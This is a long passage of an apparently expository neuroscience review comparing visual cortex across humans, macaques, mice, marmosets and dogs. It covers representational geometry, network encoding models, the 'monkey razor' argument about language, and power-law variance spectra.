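Humans and macaques may each distinguish the faces of their own kind more finely. Responses to different human faces were further apart in human IT than in monkey IT. For monkey and ape faces, the difference was in the opposite direction but not significant. Noise in the scans could inflate all the distances measured in human IT, but it is unlikely to have opposite effects on the two kinds of face. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat this as a lead for further work, which seems right with only six subjects.

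### Category or shape

Kriegeskorte and colleagues interpreted the shared geometry mainly in terms of categories. Their cluster analysis grouped the pictures by the similarity of the responses, without information about what the pictures showed. In both species it separated animate from inanimate objects, then faces from bodies among the animate ones. The animate–inanimate division was much weaker in human early visual cortex than in human IT. Pairs that crossed the boundary ranked higher in dissimilarity than pairs that did not, by an average of 36 percentile points in IT and 2 to 7 points in early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included there.

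They also tried to reproduce the clusters with simple models based on colours, silhouettes or a simulation of the primary visual cortex, and with a more complex model. None of the models produced the categories. They concluded that evolution and individual development give primate IT features that help distinguish behaviourally important categories.

Visual similarity still matters in their data. The dissimilarity matrices of human IT and human early visual cortex correlated at 0.38. All the pictures appeared in the same place and at the same size, so early visual responses probably reflected the objects' shapes. Some of this structure evidently persisted in IT.

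Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, argued that shape explains most of the geometry of monkey IT. They recorded 94 neurons in two macaques viewing 213 greyscale pictures. Cluster analysis again divided the pictures into two main groups, but about 40 per cent of the objects in each group were animate, so animacy did not distinguish them. The groups differed in area, the share of a fixed circle that each object filled. Bulky objects made up more than 60 per cent of one group and about 20 per cent of the other. Faces were close to other round things, including a cup, a ball and a sea urchin.

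They then compared the neural clusters with three sets of categories they had defined, based on meaning, shape and simple properties such as brightness. Shape and the simple properties accounted for most clusters. Meaning was needed only for a few, such as four-limbed animals and birds.

The choice of pictures probably explains part of the disagreement. About a quarter of the 92 pictures in the 2008 study were faces, which makes a large, distinct face cluster more likely, whereas Baldassi and colleagues used few faces among many kinds of object. They also sampled fewer neurons from a smaller region, and they derived their shape categories from a computer model of object recognition that extracts fairly complex features. Animals and tools tend to differ in shape, so such features can capture part of what another researcher would call category.

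More recent work often treats both as dimensions of one space. *Mapping object space dimensions* (2025) describes a proposed map of macaque IT with two perpendicular dimensions, from animate to inanimate and from stubby to spiky, and examines whether humans have it too. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* (2025) reports that selectivity for faces and bodies aligns in time with animal taxonomy but not with animacy, so "animate" may be the wrong name for the first dimension.

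Baldassi and colleagues recorded only from monkeys, so their results do not count against the match between species. If they are right, the match may reflect a shared way of analysing shape more than a shared set of concepts.

### What people's judgements add

If IT fully encoded the meaning of objects, its geometry should resemble people's judgements of similarity. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) compared the two in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*. They asked 16 people to arrange the 92 pictures, along with four others from the human experiment, on a computer screen so that similar objects were close together.

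The judgements correlated with human IT at 0.39 and showed the same divisions between animate and inanimate objects and between faces and bodies. But people also separated humans from other animals, and artificial from natural objects, much more strongly than IT did. As a result, the geometry of human IT was closer to that of monkey IT than to that of the human judgements.

Noise could have produced this result, because the judgements were more consistently organised by category than the brain data. Mur and colleagues therefore added noise to the less noisy matrices before comparing them, and the result remained. They suggest that IT provides divisions that matter to the survival of all primates, and that other brain systems add more recent or flexible ones. The difference may instead come from the tasks, because people in the scanner were attending to a small cross, while those arranging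 the pictures could take their time and use anything they knew about the objects.

### Whether monkeys can sort objects into human categories

Monkeys' behaviour can show which distinctions they can use, even though they cannot explain why they find two objects similar. *Visual Categorization*, a 2026 commentary by Wang, discusses an experiment in which three macaques learned many rules for sorting pictures. They dragged each picture to one of two boxes and inferred the rule from juice rewards. Within a week they reached about 90 per cent accuracy on animate versus inanimate objects, and they could apply the rule to new pictures. They also learned to separate natural from artificial objects, mammals from other animals, and large things from small ones.

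The monkeys did badly on rules that depend more on human knowledge. They scored between 46 and 64 per cent on objects related to fire versus water, and were at chance on objects from Western versus Eastern culture. People found both rules easy. Wang concludes that the monkeys behaved more like networks trained only on images than like humans.

The monkeys learned to separate natural from artificial objects even though that division is weak in the geometry of IT. A later stage of the brain can give more weight to a direction along which responses vary only a little, just as a linear map can turn system A into system C. An animal is therefore not limited to the largest divisions in IT's geometry. The monkeys had months of rewarded practice, however, so their success shows what they can learn, not necessarily how they would group objects on their own.

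*Evolutionary Constraints on Human Object Perception* (Koopman, Mahon and Cantlon, 2017) found that human judgements of how closely two animals are related in meaning predicted how well monkeys could tell pictures of them apart. *Testing visual perception in monkeys and humans* compared how dissimilar objects appeared to three monkeys and 16 people. Both species perceived partly hidden objects as complete, but the monkeys lacked the human tendency to confuse mirror images.

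### Larger sets of pictures

The 92 pictures used in 2008 are too few to test most fine distinctions. *Triple-N dataset* (Bao, 2026) describes macaque recordings for 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, the collection of human brain scans that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used to align brain responses across people. A thousand pictures make 499,500 pairs, more than a hundred times as many as 92 pictures do. The photographs are also more natural, since they show whole scenes instead of isolated objects. The preprint reports over 30,000 responsive units (single cells or small groups of cells) from five macaques.

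Bao reports that, with a larger and more varied set of pictures, the representational geometries of humans and macaques still matched in some respects but differed in others.

Animacy also matters beyond the original 92 pictures. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* (2026) analyses scans of three people who saw objects from 720 categories. In all three, zones that responded more strongly to animate objects alternated with zones that responded more strongly to inanimate ones. This finding concerns location in the human brain and doesn't test whether macaques have the same distances between objects. *An extensive dataset of spiking activity* (2025) provides suitable data for that test, with macaque responses to more than 25,000 images from the same picture database.

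### Which areas correspond

Comparing human IT with monkey IT assumes that the two regions are counterparts. This assumption is reasonable for such a large region but less certain for the small areas within it. For example, both species have a row of areas that respond strongly to faces, running from the back of the brain towards the front, and researchers have disagreed about how to match the areas of one species to those of the other.

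Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, tried to settle this by comparing responses to 700 of the Natural Scenes photographs. They recorded from two macaque face areas, one in the middle of the row and one further forward. There were three proposals for their human counterparts:

| Middle macaque area | Forward macaque area |
|---|---|
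| occipital face area | fusiform face area |
| rear part of the fusiform face area | front part of the fusiform face area |
| fusiform face area | face area in the anterior temporal lobe |

They correlated each recording site's responses to all the pictures with those of each human voxel, averaged the correlations and divided the average by the noise ceiling. This method compares locations by their response profiles and doesn't use the distances between pictures, so it doesn't compare geometry.

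The results favoured the third pairing. The middle macaque area matched the human fusiform area better than the occipital one, and the forward area matched the anterior temporal area better than the fusiform one. Both differences were significant but provide only modest evidence, with *p*-values of about 0.04 from seven people. A test for the second pairing narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057), so the main evidence against that pairing is the forward area's better match with the anterior temporal area. The third pairing also agrees with an independent prediction made by warping an anatomical map of the macaque brain onto the human one.

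Each monkey had electrodes in only one area, so differences between areas could partly be differences between individuals. Vinken and colleagues repeated the main analyses, leaving out one monkey at a time, and found the same pattern. They also note that the pictures that evoked the strongest responses differed between the species, and that functional correspondence alone does not establish homology. *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* applies a similar correlation to regions of macaque IT that prefer pictures of food.

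Other groups have placed human and macaque responses in a common space using hyperalignment, a method previously used to align the brains of different people. *Using a Cross-Species Common Space Approach* (Duyck, Braunlich and colleagues, 2025) did this for early visual areas in three monkeys and nine people who had watched the same videos. Every pair of areas shared some information, and areas with the same name shared more. The match was best in the primary visual cortex and worst in MT, an area that processes motion. This approach combines geometry with location by aligning whole patterns of response and identifying which areas align best.

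*An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 8,794 units in two macaques. The group correlated responses in early visual areas directly with human scans, without a common space. The correlations followed both the order of the visual areas and the part of the visual field that each location represents, so this is again a comparison of location.

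In *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys*, Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues (2026) extended the common space to the whole brain and to still pictures as well as films. They found a broadly conserved hierarchy of visual areas, but higher macaque areas shared more information with lower human areas, especially during films. This seems to conflict with Vinken and colleagues, who matched a macaque face area to a human area further forward than researchers often assume. The two studies used different stimuli and covered different parts of the brain, so both could be right. If areas with the same name are not always the best counterparts, a low score between them may partly reflect a poor choice of areas.

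### Marmosets and dogs

Marmosets are South American monkeys, more distantly related to humans than macaques are. Earlier work in which both species watched films had found that they have similarly organised brain networks for faces, bodies and scenes. In *Functional Correspondences in the Human and Marmoset Visual Cortex During Movie Watching*, Li, Xu and Calhoun (2025) reanalysed scans of 13 people and eight marmosets that had watched the same film. They compared how activity changed over time in 26 human and 25 marmoset visual areas. This tests whether locations in the two brains correspond in function, but not whether the brains represent a set of stimuli with the same geometry.

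Their results depended on the measure. Ordinary correlation and redundancy, the information that two areas each provide separately, paired areas in similar ways. Synergy, the information available only from two areas together, paired them quite differently. Synergy was strongest between a human region near the entorhinal cortex and several higher visual areas in marmosets, and Li and colleagues connect these regions with face processing. A film also exposes all visual areas to the same changes in brightness and motion, so similar activity over time is only weak evidence that two areas represent the same objects in the same way.

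Boch, Wagner and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison beyond primates in *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog*. They scanned 15 awake pet dogs and 40 people looking at the same pictures of people, dogs and inanimate objects. Both species had areas that responded more to faces and bodies than to objects, and both had at least one area that responded most to bodies. Only the humans had areas that responded most to faces. The larger number of human participants does not by itself explain this difference, since random groups of 15 people still showed the face areas.

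The study mainly compares where in the brain responses occur. It also measures how similar response patterns are within each species, but does not correlate a dog dissimilarity matrix with a human one. The within-species analysis revealed an unexpected difference: regions of the dog brain that process smell distinguished dog bodies from human bodies, and faces from objects.

The temporal lobe evolved separately in primates and in the group that includes dogs, so Boch and colleagues interpret the shared response to animate things as convergent evolution. The dog result may therefore be better evidence than the macaque match for a general pressure to separate animals from objects. But the common ancestor of dogs and humans could have distinguished animals by sight before either lineage had a temporal lobe. In that case, the two species may have inherited the distinction, and only its location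 in the brain would be new.

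## Whether a network that predicts human cortex also predicts macaque cortex

Researchers can use an artificial network to compare human and macaque cortex without deciding which macaque neuron corresponds to which human voxel. They run the same photographs through the network and fit two encoding models, one that predicts human voxel responses from the network's embeddings and one that predicts macaque neuron responses from them.

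A network can predict human and macaque cortex equally well even if the two respond to different things. System A in the toy example encodes both animacy and size, so it would perfectly predict a human area that responded only to animacy and a macaque area that responded only to size. A good comparison therefore also checks whether the same networks do best in both species, and whether a network predicts the same part of each brain's response.

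### A thousand captioned photographs

Networks trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, are among the best predictors of activity in human high-level visual cortex. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can also predict this activity, even though they receive only a caption of each picture. Some researchers have suggested that language itself shapes human vision.

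Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested the suggestion on monkeys, which have no language. They used 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The human data were scans of four people who had seen each photograph at least three times. The monkey data came from electrode arrays in six macaques, five with arrays in IT (394 units in total) and one with an array in the primary visual cortex, V1 (34 units). The monkeys saw each photograph for 150 milliseconds, typically 19 to 40 times.

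The group compared 13 vision networks trained without labels or captions, 16 language models, and 10 networks trained on pictures and text. For the language models, they averaged the embeddings of five captions per picture. They fitted a ridge regression on 500 pictures and tested it on the other 500, using each model's best layer. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured responses.

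| Region | Vision | Language | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Language models predicted the later visual areas well in both species but did much worse in the early ones, so their success was not simply due to having many adjustable weights. In two monkeys, the scores of vision and language models rose and fell together over the half-second after a picture appeared.

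Language models reached 91 per cent of the vision models' score in humans but only 77 per cent in macaques. Electrodes and scanners have different kinds of noise, but this does not obviously explain the difference, because noise alone should lower the scores of language and vision models by roughly the same proportion.

Models that did better in one species tended to do better in the other. The rank correlation between the species was 0.53 for vision models and 0.64 for language models. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.53 across 13 models is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.84.

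### Dividing up the variance

Conwell and colleagues then asked whether the models predicted the same part of each species' response. They predicted the human responses from three sources (macaque IT, the best vision model and the best language model), using each source alone and in every combination. The part that only the language model explains is

language only = R²(macaque + vision + language) − R²(macaque + vision),

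and similar subtractions give the other parts. They also did the reverse, predicting macaque IT from human cortex and the same two models.

| Source of the explained variance | Human cortex | Macaque IT |
|---|---|---|
| Other species only | about 0% | about 0% |
| Vision model only | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Language model only | 14.6% | about 0% |
| Other species and vision model | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Other species and language model | 12.1% | 25.4% |
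| Both models, but not the other species | about 0% | 13.1% |
| All three | 46.6% | 38.2% |

In total, 67 per cent of the explainable variance in human cortex was shared with macaque IT and at least one model (8.3 + 12.1 + 46.6). Each column adds up to 100 per cent, which suggests that "explainable" means the variance that the three sources together explained. If so, the figure leaves out any reliable human response that none of them explained.

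Conwell and colleagues reasoned that if language caused the difference between the species, the language model should explain more of the uniquely human variance than the vision model does, but it explained slightly less. That test is too demanding, because language could account for some of the difference without accounting for most of it. The language model alone explained 14.6 per cent of the variance in humans and almost none in macaques, as we would expect if language influenced human vision.

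But uneven sampling could also produce this result. The human data covered almost 30,000 voxels and the macaque data only 394 units. Some of the "uniquely human" variance may reflect information that macaque IT contains but the electrodes did not record. In the reverse analysis, the human voxels may have already captured nearly everything the language model could have added. Recording from many more sites in macaque IT would help separate these explanations.

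### What monkeys can show about language

Language models can predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques, which have no language, as they can in humans. Conwell and colleagues therefore argue that this success is poor evidence that language has shaped human vision, an argument they call the "monkey razor". In terms of the likelihood ratio introduced earlier, the macaque result shows that a language model is quite likely to predict human visual cortex even if language has had no effect on it.

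This part of the argument is sound, and the result has a plausible explanation. People write captions about what they can see, and things with related names often look alike or appear together. A language model can therefore learn some of the structure of the visual world from text, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. Conwell and colleagues also cite work in which language models failed to predict responses to events in films or to more abstract features of pictures.

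However, they also conclude that, other things being equal, an effect found in both species cannot be due to language. This does not follow, because the same effect can have different causes. People without flu can have fevers, but flu still causes some fevers. Part of the match between human visual cortex and language models could come from visual statistics and part from language.

Conwell and colleagues acknowledge other differences between the human and monkey data. Brain scans may include late feedback from other areas, which the short time window used for the electrodes would exclude. The monkeys had also seen far less varied scenes than the people had.

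More direct evidence would come from people whose language systems differ. *Language modulates vision* (2025) reports that, in four datasets, networks trained with captions or category labels explained some activity in human visual cortex that a network trained only on images did not. In 33 stroke patients, the fit between the networks and the left visual cortex varied with the condition of the nerve fibres connecting it to the angular gyrus, a region involved in language. This evidence concerns differences among humans, so the razor is not grounds for dismissing it. It is still correlational, however, and the angular gyrus has functions besides language.

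Behaviour also suggests a difference between the species. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* reports that the macaques that learned to sort pictures behaved most like networks trained only on images, whereas people's choices were closer to those of networks trained to align images with language. But people could have used knowledge about the objects that their visual cortex doesn't represent.

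### How flexible the map should be

All these encoding scores depend on how much the regression is allowed to change the network's embedding. Conwell and colleagues' regression had 5,920 numbers per picture with which to predict each voxel. That much freedom lets networks with quite different geometries reach similar scores, a problem Avitan and Golan demonstrated with human judgements. Matching units one to one is too strict, because even two healthy brains would fail the test, since the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people.

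Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose comparing a network with an animal using only the maps needed to compare one animal with another. Their "inter-animal transform class" is the smallest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's, in the same brain area, as accurately as possible. The network passes if it can't be distinguished from another member of the species with these maps.

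Given two animals, researchers can predict either animal's neural responses from the other's, so they must also test predictions in both directions when comparing a network with an animal. A network could predict every mouse neuron and still have thousands of features that no mouse has. Predicting the network from the mouse would reveal this mismatch.

#### The effect of the activation function

Thobani and colleagues first studied a simulated population of copies of one image network, each trained from different random starting values. Linear regression from one copy to another worked only moderately well in the middle layers. The cause was the activation function. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, here softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which turns large negative sums into values near zero. Neurons have a similar limit because they cannot fire at a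 negative rate.

Suppose a unit in one network computes the sums −3, −1, 1 and 3 for four pictures, and a unit in another network computes the same sums with the signs reversed. A straight line relates the two sets of sums perfectly. After softplus, the first unit's outputs are 0.05, 0.31, 1.31 and 3.05, and the second unit's are the same numbers in reverse order. A straight line now explains only 65 per cent of the variance.

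The simulated networks followed this pattern at every layer, with sums that were close to linearly related and outputs that were less so. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation "zippering". They corrected for it by undoing the activation function in the first network, applying a linear map and then applying the activation function again. In the four-picture example, this method recovers the second unit exactly. In the simulated population, it predicted responses much better than linear regression, and a far more flexible seven-layer network did not do substantially better than this method.

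A good class of maps should also distinguish one brain area from another. Thobani and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same layer or area in different subjects, and *b* is the average dissimilarity between different layers or areas. With made-up values, a good map might give *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, for a score of 0.67. A very strict map might give *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, for a score of 0.11, because it makes everything look different. This is why strict unit matching did badly in the simulation. The seven-layer network also scored below the zippering map, because it made different layers look too similar.

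#### Mice and humans

The results for mice were similar. Thobani and colleagues used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice shown 118 stimuli. Between mice, an approximate version of the zippering map was the most accurate method, followed by linear regression and then unit matching. This suggests that the inputs to neurons may be more alike across mice than the neurons' firing rates are, although nobody measured the inputs directly.

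In human scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression was the best method and the activation function made no visible difference. Thobani and colleagues suspect that voxels are too coarse to show its effect. Predicting the networks from the brain clearly separated networks that arrange their units in a spatial map, like the cortex, from those that do not, and favoured certain networks with spatial maps, whereas predicting the brain from the networks barely distinguished the two groups.

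Thobani and colleagues compared a few existing methods, so their best method may not be the strictest one that works. Predicting a network from neural recordings is also harder to interpret, because a recording that misses most of an area's neurons will predict the network badly even if the full area would predict it well.

By this standard, Conwell and colleagues chose a suitable kind of map for human scans but tested only one direction. Their scores therefore do not measure how much information the networks contain that neither species represents. Researchers could also use the same framework to compare species directly, by testing whether a map from a macaque to a human needs more freedom than a map between two macaques.

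### Agreement on individual pictures

A different approach is to compare only the information that matters for a task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, start from the fact that two observers can be equally accurate at telling cats from dogs yet find different pictures difficult. Their measure works as follows:

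1. Reduce each system's responses to 25 dimensions.
2. For a pair of categories, find the direction that best separates them in each system.
3. Project every picture onto that direction. Its position, the "decision variable", shows how strongly the system's responses favour one category over the other.
4. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across the pictures within each category, then average over all categories and pairs.

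Correlating within a category prevents two systems from scoring well merely because both distinguish cats from dogs. To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each system's units into two halves and divided the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system. If the halves correlate at 0.8 in both systems and the systems correlate at 0.4, the corrected value is 0.5.

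They applied this to 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, placed on natural scenes. Two macaques had viewed the pictures while electrodes recorded 100 neurons in each animal, from IT and from V4, the area before it. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57, and those of pairs of image networks correlated about as strongly. The average correlation between networks and monkeys was only 0.29.

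Agreement with the monkeys also fell as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. The correlation was −0.70 across 43 networks, and −0.84 with one monkey from a second dataset. Neither larger training sets nor adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause errors, increased the agreement. The adversarially trained networks agreed strongly with one another (0.69) but only weakly with the monkeys (0.27). Networks can therefore converge on representations that brains do not share.

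These results do not contradict Conwell and colleagues' fairly high encoding scores. An encoding model can use whichever features of a network best predict a neuron, even if those features contribute little to how the network separates categories. Decision-variable correlation does not allow features to be selected in this way.

The size of the gap is less certain. Even raw pixels correlated with the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20, so some of the networks' 0.29 may come from simple properties of the pictures. Qian and colleagues also used the last layer before the output in every network. An earlier layer of a deep, accurate network might match IT better, in which case their choice would exaggerate the decline. The main dataset included only two monkeys, which is too few to establish how much monkeys normally differ.

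### Whether better networks make worse models of the brain

For several years after 2013, image networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted inferotemporal cortex better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley and others, 2023) reported that this trend had reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the claim to three kinds of data.

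On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also predicted inferior temporal (IT) cortex better, up to about 70 per cent accuracy, where they explained about half of the variance in the neurons. Beyond that, predictions became worse. Recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that beat humans on a version of ImageNet, predicted these neurons no better than a small network from 2019. In the third test, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied on quite different parts, including backgrounds and watermarks.

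The trend lines for these tests follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. They show that the best matches get worse as accuracy increases, but they don't show that every improvement in accuracy makes a network less like a brain.

Linsley and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to train networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked. These networks became better at predicting macaque IT. This suggests that humans and macaques rely on some of the same visual features, since information from humans would otherwise be unlikely to improve predictions for macaques.

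*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), the largest study of the question, tested more than 600 networks on eight macaque and human datasets. Networks matched the brain better as their training data and computing power increased, but in every dataset the match levelled off rather than declining. Differences between network designs were large with little training and shrank with more. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) had found a similar plateau, although agreement with behaviour kept improving.

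Most of the 600 networks came from a controlled collection in which the training data, size and computing power varied systematically. Linsley and colleagues surveyed networks that differed in many ways at once, so the decline they found may come from particular designs or training methods more than from higher accuracy. There is therefore stronger evidence that scaling has stopped making networks more like the visual cortex than that it makes them less like it. Even a plateau is some evidence against the idea that networks and brains converge on the same representation as networks get larger.

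Gokce and colleagues also trained networks further on brain recordings, alternating this with ordinary training on object recognition. Training on one dataset usually improved predictions for the others, even when the recording methods differed. The macaque data came from electrodes and the human data from scans and sensors outside the head, so some of this transfer was between species. The gains were small, at most about 0.01 to 0.02, and the networks became slightly less accurate at recognising objects. Using more pictures to fit the regression had a much larger effect, so low scores in small studies may partly result from fitting the regression to too little data.

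### A fragile comparison of learning rules

Comparisons of this kind can also depend on small technical choices. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared human scans and macaque recordings with small networks of one design, which were either trained with one of four learning rules or left untrained. In IT, the ranking of the five conditions in one species did not correlate with the ranking in the other. This is weak evidence of a difference between the species, because with five conditions only a perfectly matching or perfectly reversed ranking could be significant, and the two species had seen different pictures.

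In August 2026, Leutenegger issued a correction because a software fault had kept the networks for two of the learning rules in training mode during the tests, so they processed the pictures differently from the rest. After fixing the fault, Leutenegger repeated the macaque tests with one network per condition. The rule based on spike timing still scored highest in V1, but the score for predictive coding, which had also seemed to do well, fell from 0.210 to 0.178, the same as for the untrained network. The rankings in V4 and IT also changed. Leutenegger has not yet recalculated the correlations between the species.

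A related finding, that an untrained network matched human V1 better than a trained one, has held up less well. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that the advantage appeared with pictures 224 pixels wide but not with pictures 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), Leutenegger repeated the comparison with 28 combinations of reasonable analysis choices. Five favoured the untrained network, nine the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. The untrained network's advantage depended largely on whether the analysis removed a pattern of activity common to all the pictures. In a second human dataset with its standard normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

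## How variance is spread across dimensions in mouse and human visual cortex

Most of the comparisons between species so far depended on showing both species the same pictures. Comparing how the variance of each population response is spread across its dimensions requires neither shared stimuli nor matched neurons, so researchers can compare the curve from a mouse with the curve from a person who saw different pictures.

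### Principal components and power laws

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in a response space along which the responses vary most, called the first principal component. The second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The components' variances, in descending order, form the variance spectrum. In system A from the toy example, the first component is animacy, with a variance of 4, and the second is size, with a variance of 0.25.

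In a power-law spectrum, the variance of the *n*th component is

λₙ = λ₁ / n^α,

where the exponent α sets how fast the variance falls. With a first variance of 1 and 1,000 components, three exponents give these values:

| Exponent α | 10th component | 100th | 1,000th | Share of variance in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 39% |
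| 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 78% |

A small exponent means that many dimensions contribute, and a large one means that a few dominate.

### Ten thousand mouse neurons

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) measured the spectrum in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice. They used calcium imaging to record about 10,000 neurons at once while showing a mouse about 2,800 natural images, twice each.

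Ordinary PCA would count noise as variance, so they developed cross-validated PCA (cvPCA). It finds the components from the first showing of the images, then gives each image a score on each component for both showings. The estimated variance of a component is the average, over images, of

(score in first showing) × (score in second showing).

Noise in one showing is unrelated to noise in the other, so its contribution averages out to zero and the response to the image remains.

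The variance fell roughly as 1/*n*, an exponent of 1. This pattern persisted when the researchers "whitened" the natural images, removing the images' own power-law spectrum, which suggests that the pattern did not simply come from that spectrum.

### Why the variance cannot fall too slowly

A neural population can carry the most information when its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which gives a flat spectrum. But a useful code should be smooth, so that nearly identical images evoke nearly identical responses. Stringer and colleagues proved that a code cannot be smooth if its spectrum is too flat.

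A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the stimulus is a single angle and that each component of the response is a wave around the circle, with *k* cycles and variance λₖ. A small turn δ changes a wave with more cycles by more, so the squared change in the whole response is roughly proportional to

δ² Σ k²λₖ.

If λₖ is 1/*k*, the terms of the sum are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the total grows without limit as components are added, and a tiny turn could change the response by a large amount. The sum stays finite only if the variance falls faster than 1/*k*³.

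Stimuli that vary along *d* dimensions allow many more waves of each fineness. The number with up to *k* cycles grows as *k*^*d*, so the *n*th component has about *n*^(1/*d*) cycles. The sum becomes Σ n^(2/d) λₙ, which is finite only if

α > 1 + 2/d.

The limit is 3 for one dimension, but it approaches 1 for natural images, which vary in a great many ways. Stringer and colleagues also found steeper spectra for simpler sets of stimuli, as the theory predicts. They concluded that mouse V1 is about as high-dimensional as a smooth code can be. (A real brain has a finite number of neurons, so the sum can never be infinite, but a slow fall would still make the code very sensitive to small changes.)

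### A bias in the estimate

Later work has weakened the case for an exponent of 1. Pospisil and Pillow (2024) showed in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that cvPCA removes noise from the variances of the components but not from their directions. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* describes the same problem.

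Suppose the true variances along two directions are 4 and 1, and noise rotates the estimated components by 30 degrees. Even a perfect measurement along the rotated directions would give variances of 3.25 and 1.75, so the spectrum would look too flat. In simulations based on the mouse recordings, cvPCA underestimated the exponent.

Pospisil and Pillow instead estimate the average of the variances, the average of their squares, of their cubes and so on, then look for the spectrum that best fits these averages. Each average can be estimated from noisy data without bias, and without estimating the directions.

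Two power laws fitted all seven of the original recordings better than one did. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components, which held about 30 per cent of the variance, and about 1.2 for the rest. Reaching 75 per cent of the variance took 357 components on average, compared with 902 for a 1/*n* spectrum. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than the earlier work suggested.

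The corrected spectrum is still consistent with the smoothness theorem, which concerns the later components, because their exponent of 1.2 is above the limit. But it contradicts the claim that mouse V1 sits exactly at the limit. Pospisil and Pillow also question whether a spectrum that falls more slowly is always more efficient. When inputs are noisy, the best strategy can be to average over them, which steepens the spectrum. The two exponents might therefore reflect noise rather than smoothness.

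*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the same data with a method that can detect curved surfaces, to test whether the responses lay on one with only a few dimensions. The method estimated about 150 dimensions.

### The human spectrum

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed the fMRI scans of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. It used every voxel that responded to pictures, between 12,000 and 18,000 per person.

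Their method, cross-decomposition, finds the directions along which responses to two showings of the same images vary together. It then measures how strongly the responses vary together along those directions for new images. A component must therefore be reliable across repeats and generalise to new images, whereas cvPCA tests only reliability. Most later components were too weak to detect individually, so the researchers averaged them in groups that widened with rank.

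The variance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude, with an exponent of about 1.6. The spectra were similar in all eight people and in the visual areas from V1 to V4. When the researchers shuffled the images, the measured variance fell to about zero, so noise alone does not explain the result. They acknowledge that other long-tailed distributions, such as a lognormal, might fit as well.

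This 1.6 is not directly comparable with the 1.0 or 1.2 from mice, because different estimators give different exponents even for the same data. An earlier conference paper, *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024), applied cross-decomposition to V1 in both species. The spectrum had the same general form in both, but the exponent was 1.19 in mice and 1.85 in humans, each with a standard deviation of 0.11. With these exponents, the hundredth component has about 0.4 per cent of the first one's variance in mice and 0.02 per cent in humans.

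The instruments could explain some of this difference, since voxels would weaken any component in which neighbouring neurons respond differently. Gauthaman and colleagues therefore measured each component's spatial scale, meaning how coarse its pattern is across the cortex. Coarser components had more variance in both species, and the relation followed a power law with an exponent of about 5.4 in humans and 5.3 in mice. However, the mouse exponent had a standard deviation of 1.1, so the species could still differ considerably.

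### Macaques and networks

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1. This is weaker evidence than the mouse result because it comes from only 166 neurons, and the analysis used cvPCA, which has the bias Pospisil and Pillow later described. Gauthaman and colleagues also report a power law in a larger set of macaque electrode recordings.

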